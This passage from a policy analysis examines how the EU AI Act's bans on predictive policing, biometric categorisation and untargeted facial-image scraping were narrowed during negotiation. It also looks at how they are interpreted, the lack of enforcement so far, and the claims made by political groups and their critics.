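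Some of the Commission's other examples stretch the exception. It would allow a judge deciding on pre-trial detention to use a tool that factors in the defendant's age group, social behaviour, income and employment status, and would also allow tools that help to decide on a prisoner's early release. However, the exception covers a person's "involvement" in a criminal activity, which most naturally means something the person has done or is preparing, while bail and parole decisions depend partly on what the person may do later. The Commission can answer that a tool may fall outside the ban even without the exception, because a tool that relies on a real criminal record is not based solely on a profile. That defence is stronger for tools used on convicted prisoners than for those used on defendants awaiting trial.

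The Commission also considers it lawful to use software that picks out dangerous behaviour in a crowd, if the behaviour is reasonably suspicious and a human meaningfully assesses the result before anyone acts. But the supposed fact comes from the software, so the human assessment is hardly "already" based on it. Much depends on whether the officer can see for himself what the person was doing.

The ban can apply not only to the police but also to a company that analyses data for them, or to a bank that must screen its customers for money laundering. A bank falls outside the ban if it keeps to the data and human checks that anti-money-laundering law requires. According to the European Commission, the ban generally does not cover a business that profiles customers only to protect its own interests. It also generally does not cover the scoring of companies, unless the company is in effect one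 person, such as a sole trader.

### Benefit fraud and administrative offences

Parliament's ban also covered administrative offences, which authorities can punish without a criminal prosecution. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the kind of harm at stake. The European Commission cites it as similar to an example in which a tax authority uses AI to look for fraud among families receiving childcare benefit. The system profiles them by criteria such as low income and dual nationality, and sorts suspects into categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence". Many families lose the benefit, are told to repay what they received and cannot use standard debt repayment arrangements.

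The Dutch national ombudsman's 2017 report on the affair concerned 232 families whom the tax authority had treated with disproportionate harshness. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, another government risk-scoring system, was unlawful. Both cases predate the AI Act, so Europe already had laws against such treatment. A ban would have spared the victims from having to prove disproportion or discrimination after the damage was done.

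The final Article 5(1)(d) covers only criminal offences because, according to the Commission, prosecuting administrative offences in principle intrudes less on people's rights. The Dutch affair is a strong counterexample, since a family can fall into severe debt without facing a criminal charge.

Another part of Article 5 may fill the gap left by Parliament's loss. The Commission lists the childcare example under the ban on social scoring, which prohibits using a person's behaviour or characteristics to treat them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. The social scoring ban requires more proof than amendment 224 would have. A government also cannot escape the ban on crime prediction just by calling an offence administrative, because the Court of Justice considers the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as the offence's label in national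 law.

### The migration proposals that Parliament left out

Amendments 1322, 1328 and 1332 of June 2022 would have prohibited profiling migrants and forecasting migration. The European Parliament left both prohibitions out of the list it adopted a year later, before the trilogues began, so the governments cannot have removed them in those talks.

The result for migrants resembles that for lie detectors at the border. In the Council's December package, the list of high-risk uses in Henning's document includes AI that assesses the security, health or irregular-migration risk of someone entering a member state. That entry is already marked as a draft agreement. The list has no entry for forecasting migration. Amendment 224 might have indirectly stopped some profiling of migrants where irregular entry is an administrative offence under national law, but the final text removed that possibility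 too.

The ban on social scoring offers migrants some protection. The European Commission thinks the ban may apply to a surveillance system in a refugee camp that evaluates, over time, whether particular people are likely to abscond. But the Commission sees no breach in using data about people's behaviour in a camp to decide on their resettlement or employment, if the data are relevant and the authorities follow EU migration law.

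### The Group's claim and its critics

The Act bans AI from predicting whether a person might commit a crime only when the prediction is based solely on the person's profile or personality. It allows other such predictions, and its Annex of high-risk uses sets rules for police tools that make them. The European Commission states that Article 5(1)(d) does not outlaw crime prediction as such. Benifei was therefore wrong to claim in the S&D Group's March 2024 statement that, thanks to the Group, AI "will not be able to predict whether a person might commit a crime".

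The Group's claim of credit is better founded than its description of the law. The ban was in the draft report that Benifei wrote with Tudorache, and a Socialist signed the amendment that tried to extend it to places. The Group can therefore show an earlier and more direct role in this ban than in the one on emotion recognition, though it shared the authorship with a liberal.

Fair Trials, a criminal justice organisation that had called for a ban since 2021, described the December deal as containing only a "partial version" of it. During the last trilogue, campaign groups had accused governments of "extremist demands" on predictive policing and biometric categorisation in the open letter that Amnesty International published, and argued that the tools do not keep people safe. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* similarly concludes, in more neutral terms, that the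 law prohibits a particular kind of individual risk assessment and leaves other crime forecasting lawful.

Critics mainly complain that the ban covers few of the systems that police actually use, and the European examples support them. CAS and Precobs score places, and OxRec scores people who already have a criminal record, so all three appear to fall outside the ban. The best evidence against this complaint is the tool for scoring children, which the European Commission considers likely to be illegal and whose results can follow a child for years. The ban may also deter companies from developing products that score the general public, though this benefit would be hard to observe.

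### Enforcement since 2025

Authorities have been able to enforce the prohibition since 2 August 2025, six months after it began to apply. Another article in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series reported that, about a year after the Commission issued its guidelines, no authority had announced enforcement or other regulatory action under any of the Article 5 bans. This could be because police forces gave up unlawful tools, because they had few to begin with, or because regulators had not yet looked for them.

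A regulator who examines a system will have to know what data it uses, how much each element contributes to the score and what the police knew before they ran it. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, likewise stresses in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires an assessment of each case. For predictive policing, the hardest cases will be systems that combine a profile with a few entries from police files. The Commission's test of "real, substantial and meaningful" elements does not settle how much weight those entries must carry, or whether a record of repeated stops, which may reflect only where the police chose to patrol, counts as an objective fact.

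## Biometric categorisation and facial-image scraping: one ban narrowed, one kept almost intact

Biometric categorisation software sorts people into groups by their face, voice or walk, without naming them. It works like emotion recognition software, except that the labels are groups, such as a religion or an age band, and the measurements may include voice pitch or stride length. The European Commission gives the example of an advertising screen that chooses adverts by the viewer's age or gender.

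How well this works depends on the trait. A good photograph shows eye colour but not religion. A system that guesses religion from faces has to rely on features that happened to correlate with religion in its training pictures, such as skin colour or a beard. It will then assign that religion to everyone who looks similar, whatever they believe.

### From an open list of traits to a closed one

Parltrack lists two proposals from June 2022 under Birgit Sippel's name. Amendment 1298 would have banned the use of remote biometric categorisation in public places, whatever the category, which would probably have made the advertising screen illegal. Amendment 1300 would have applied everywhere, but only to sensitive traits. These were race and ethnic origin, religion, disability, political and sexual orientation, gender and gender identity, whether someone is a migrant or a citizen, and the other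 grounds that EU anti-discrimination and data protection rules protect. It also covered "other AI systems", so it would have banned software that guessed someone's religion from their name or their shopping.

Amendment 217, which the European Parliament adopted a year later, took the phrase "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics" from amendment 1300. It left out the list and the reference to other AI systems, and it allowed approved therapeutic uses if the person gave specific informed consent. Parliament did not adopt the separate ban for public places.

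The closed list of traits came from the governments. The December 2023 package that Henning published listed six, and the final Article 5(1)(g) lists the same six: race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation.

| | Amendment 1300, June 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Council, December 2023 | Final Article 5(1)(g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
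| Traits | Open list | Any sensitive or protected trait | Six named traits | The same six |
| Data | Any | Biometric and "biometric-based" | Biometric | Biometric |
| Exceptions | None | Approved therapy, with consent | Traits directly linked to a specific crime or threat | Labelling or filtering datasets; categorising data in law enforcement |
| Sale covered | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The final ban dropped gender, gender identity, disability, and migration and citizenship status. It also dropped explicit mention of ethnic origin, although EU data protection law protects "racial or ethnic origin" as a pair. The Greens had asked in plenary for a ban on systems purported to recognise gender, but the final law permits them.

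Some of the omitted traits may also escape the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission, those rules apply to categorisation by characteristics that Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects, which include health and ethnic origin but not gender, age or citizenship. A company that sells a gender classifier could therefore argue that it faces neither the ban nor the duties on testing and oversight.

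Technology companies also complained about Parliament's open wording. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act Negotiators Shouldn’t Forget Critical Provisions, As Foundation Models Overshadow Debate* warned that the text under negotiation would ban software that protects children by estimating internet users' ages. A week before the final trilogue, industry associations used DOT Europe's *Joint Statement on Biometric Categorization in the EU AI Act* (2023) to urge lawmakers not to neglect the subject for the sake of speed.

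The warning about age was reasonable. Age is one of the grounds on which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination, so amendment 217 probably did ban facial age checks. But lawmakers could have solved this narrow problem by exempting age checks, and kept the protection for gender, disability and migration status that the closed list removed.

### The exception for datasets and the police

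Article 5(1)(g) exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and the "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". It does not include the exception the governments had sought for traits linked to a crime.

The exemption for labelling is easy to defend. To check whether a recruitment tool works equally well for different ethnic groups, a developer needs data labelled by ethnicity. The European Commission notes that the Act may require such labelling, because high-risk systems must meet data-quality standards. It also gives the example of sorting patients' images by skin colour to help diagnose cancer.

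The words about law enforcement are harder to interpret. Read literally, they let the police categorise anyone by any trait, including religion, without having to show a link to a crime. That would be more than the governments had asked for in December. On a narrower reading, the police may sort only images that they already hold lawfully, and only by visible features. Recital 30 of the adopted law supports the narrower reading, since its example is sorting images by hair or eye colour.

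Recitals 40 and 41 also support it. Ireland and Denmark have long-standing opt-outs from parts of EU justice policy, and these recitals release them from the categorisation ban where it concerns police and judicial cooperation in criminal matters. They would not need that release if the exception already freed every police force in the Union. The recitals also release both countries from the ban on predictive policing.

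The European Commission also treats the exception as one for datasets. In its example, police who have a collection of images of suspected child sexual abuse may use AI to sort the victims by gender, age, hair colour or scars, and to compare the abusers' hands by finger length or tattoos. Most of this would be lawful without the exception, because age, gender and hair colour are not among the six traits.

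The legality of sorting the same images by ethnicity is less certain, and none of the Commission's examples covers it. A filter for skin colour is lawful because the Commission distinguishes skin colour from race. Software that assigns each face to an ethnic group comes much closer to inferring race. The police could defend it as labelling a lawful dataset, and would have a fair chance of success with a closed collection of evidence. Their case would be much weaker for a street camera that picks out passers-by of one ethnic group, because there is no dataset to label until the camera creates one. The distinction between skin colour and race is little comfort to someone such a camera singles out for having dark skin.

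The governments wanted an exception because some crimes have a religious or political motive, according to a note in the December text that Henning published. A suspect's beliefs may well matter in such an investigation, but detectives can learn them from messages, witnesses or the suspect's own statements, while software can only guess at them from a face. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch said that member states seemed to have backed "some of the most foolish systems" imaginable, which is a fair description of systems that try to read religion or politics from faces.

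### Guessing religion and estimating age

The final law bans systems that infer religion from faces. The European Commission applies the ban to any system that "claims to be capable" of doing so, so a supplier cannot escape the ban by showing that its product does not work. The Commission also applies it to software that infers religion from tattoos or race from a voice.

However, the Commission does not count clothes and accessories as biometric data. A camera that picks out women in headscarves, or people wearing crosses, is therefore outside the ban, although a headscarf reveals far more about religion than the shape of a face does. The ban does not cover social media activity either. A political party may not use AI to guess voters' opinions from the faces in their uploaded photos, but Article 5(1)(g) does not stop it from using the posts they liked. Amendment 1300 would have covered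 both, because it was not limited to biometric systems.

Estimating age from a face is lawful. A filter that lets a shopper try on glasses by video is also lawful, because the Act's definition of biometric categorisation excludes features that are strictly necessary to another commercial service and inseparable from it. The ban covers only systems that categorise people individually, so an estimate for a whole crowd, made without examining its members, is lawful even if it concerns religion or race. Amendment 1380, otherwise almost identical to amendment 1300, would have covered groups.

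### How a scraped database works

Facial recognition, unlike categorisation, can identify a specific person. The software converts a photograph into a string of numbers that describes the face, then searches a reference database for similar strings, so it can find only people who are in the database. A police collection of custody photographs leaves out most of the population, but a database scraped from the internet can include anyone who has appeared in a picture online.

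Clearview AI built its service on such a database. In the European Commission's description of this kind of service, a program searches sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Venmo for images that contain faces. It saves each image with its web address and sometimes the location and the person's name. The company then converts the faces into numbers and indexes them. When a customer uploads a picture of a stranger, the service converts it in the same way and looks for a match, which can lead the customer to the page where the original appeared. The Commission adds that people do not consent to this use by posting their own photographs.

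### Where the scraping ban lost ground

Amendment 1288, which Parltrack also lists under Sippel's name, would have banned building any biometric database by "untargeted or generalised scraping" of social media profiles, CCTV footage or equivalent sources. The ban would have covered voices and gaits as well as faces, whether or not the scraper used AI.

The European Parliament narrowed this to AI systems and facial images in amendment 225. Amendment 225 otherwise went further than amendment 1288, because it named the whole internet as a source and banned the sale of scraping systems as well as their use. The governments accepted its wording almost entirely. Their December package added "in line with EU data protection law" in brackets, which might have weakened the ban, but the final text left the phrase out. The final Article 5(1)(e) differs from amendment 225 only in that its ban on putting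 such systems into service covers those put into service "for this specific purpose".

Parliament therefore did most of the narrowing itself, before the trilogues. A company can now scrape online videos to build a searchable database of voices without breaching Article 5, even though a voice, like a face, can identify a person.

Parliament also left out amendment 1316, which would have stopped the police from using private facial recognition databases. This was a larger loss than the limit to faces. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, Article 5(1)(e) targets the steps before facial recognition, and a separate provision covers recognition itself. Article 5(1)(e) prohibits building or enlarging a scraped database, but not searching one. It does not apply to a database that a company completed before February 2025 and has not enlarged by AI scraping since. Police can search such a database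 without breaching this ban, although Parliament's 2021 resolution had called for a ban on private databases like Clearview's.

Data protection law fills much of the gap. The European Commission states that this law gives nobody a legal basis for untargeted scraping of faces to build such a database, or for using the result. The AI Act's main addition is to let authorities act against a firm that sells the scraping tool but never holds a photograph itself.

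### Targeted searches and training sets

The European Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as possible. A search for pictures of one suspect, or of the victims whom traffickers advertise online, is targeted and therefore lawful. A company cannot avoid the ban by scraping one group after another until it has covered everyone. Untargeted scraping remains banned even if the company obeys websites' instructions to keep automated programs out.

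The Commission is more lenient towards services that search the internet for the face in a photograph, because it regards these searches as targeted. This is questionable because, although the customer is looking for one person, a service that answers within seconds has probably already indexed the faces of many other people, which the ban prohibits.

A developer may also scrape millions of faces to train an AI model, as long as nobody uses the collection to identify the people in it. The Commission gives the example of a model that generates pictures of fictitious people. But it also says that a database falls under the ban if it *can* be used for facial recognition, whatever its main purpose. The two statements are compatible if a training set has no index for looking people up. If the developer added an index later, regulators would have to decide whether this counts as creating a database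 through scraping. Data protection law applies to the training set in any case.

### Clearview in court and enforcement of the bans

Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined Clearview £7.5 million. The dispute has since reached the Court of Appeal, which scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. The case concerns how far UK data protection law applies to companies abroad. Like the EU law from which it derives, it can apply to a foreign company that monitors the behaviour of people in the country. Burt (2026) reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. The campaign group Privacy International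 argues that serving foreign police forces does not exempt the company from the law.

In July 2026, a US federal appeals panel threw out a settlement of class-action claims against Clearview. In the panel's view, the deal served mainly to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payment (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*).

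Neither case involves the AI Act, and the Act might not apply to a company in Clearview's position. Under recital 22, it applies to a system operated outside the EU if the operator intends its output to be used in the Union. An American company that scraped images of Europeans' faces but sold its searches only to American police could argue that it had no such intention. The people in the photographs would then have to rely on data protection law, and on courts rejecting arguments like the one Clearview is making in London.

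By early 2026, national authorities had not announced any action under these two bans either. The guidelines had been available in all official EU languages only since 29 July 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur.

### The critics and the Group's claim

The day after the December deal, the digital rights network EDRi complained in *EU AI Act* (2023) that the Act had not lived up to its potential to put people first. ECNL, a group that works on civil society law, warned more specifically in *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* that governments could use a blanket exemption for national security to bypass the Act's safeguards. The final law contains that exemption, so an intelligence service, or a private contractor working exclusively for national security purposes, may sort people by religion without breaching Article 5. But recital 24 brings a system back under the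 Act if the police use it for ordinary law enforcement, so governments cannot exempt a police tool just by buying it for the security service first.

Benifei claimed in the S&D Group's March 2024 statement that, thanks to the Group, AI systems would not be able to deduce a person's "ethnic, religious or political affiliation" from biometric data. This is closer to the law than his claim about crime prediction. It is accurate for religion and politics in most settings, apart from national security and whatever the law enforcement exception turns out to permit. Its accuracy for ethnicity, which Benifei treated as settled, depends on whether the courts read "race" to include ethnic origin. They probably will, because EU law links the two closely.

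The Group can fairly claim some of the credit. Parliament's ban used the central phrase of an amendment that a Socialist had signed, and Benifei reportedly opposed the Council's package, with its exception for crimes and threats. His statement did not mention gender, disability or migration status, which the Group's negotiators had given up. It did not mention the scraping ban either, although the trilogues weakened that ban least.
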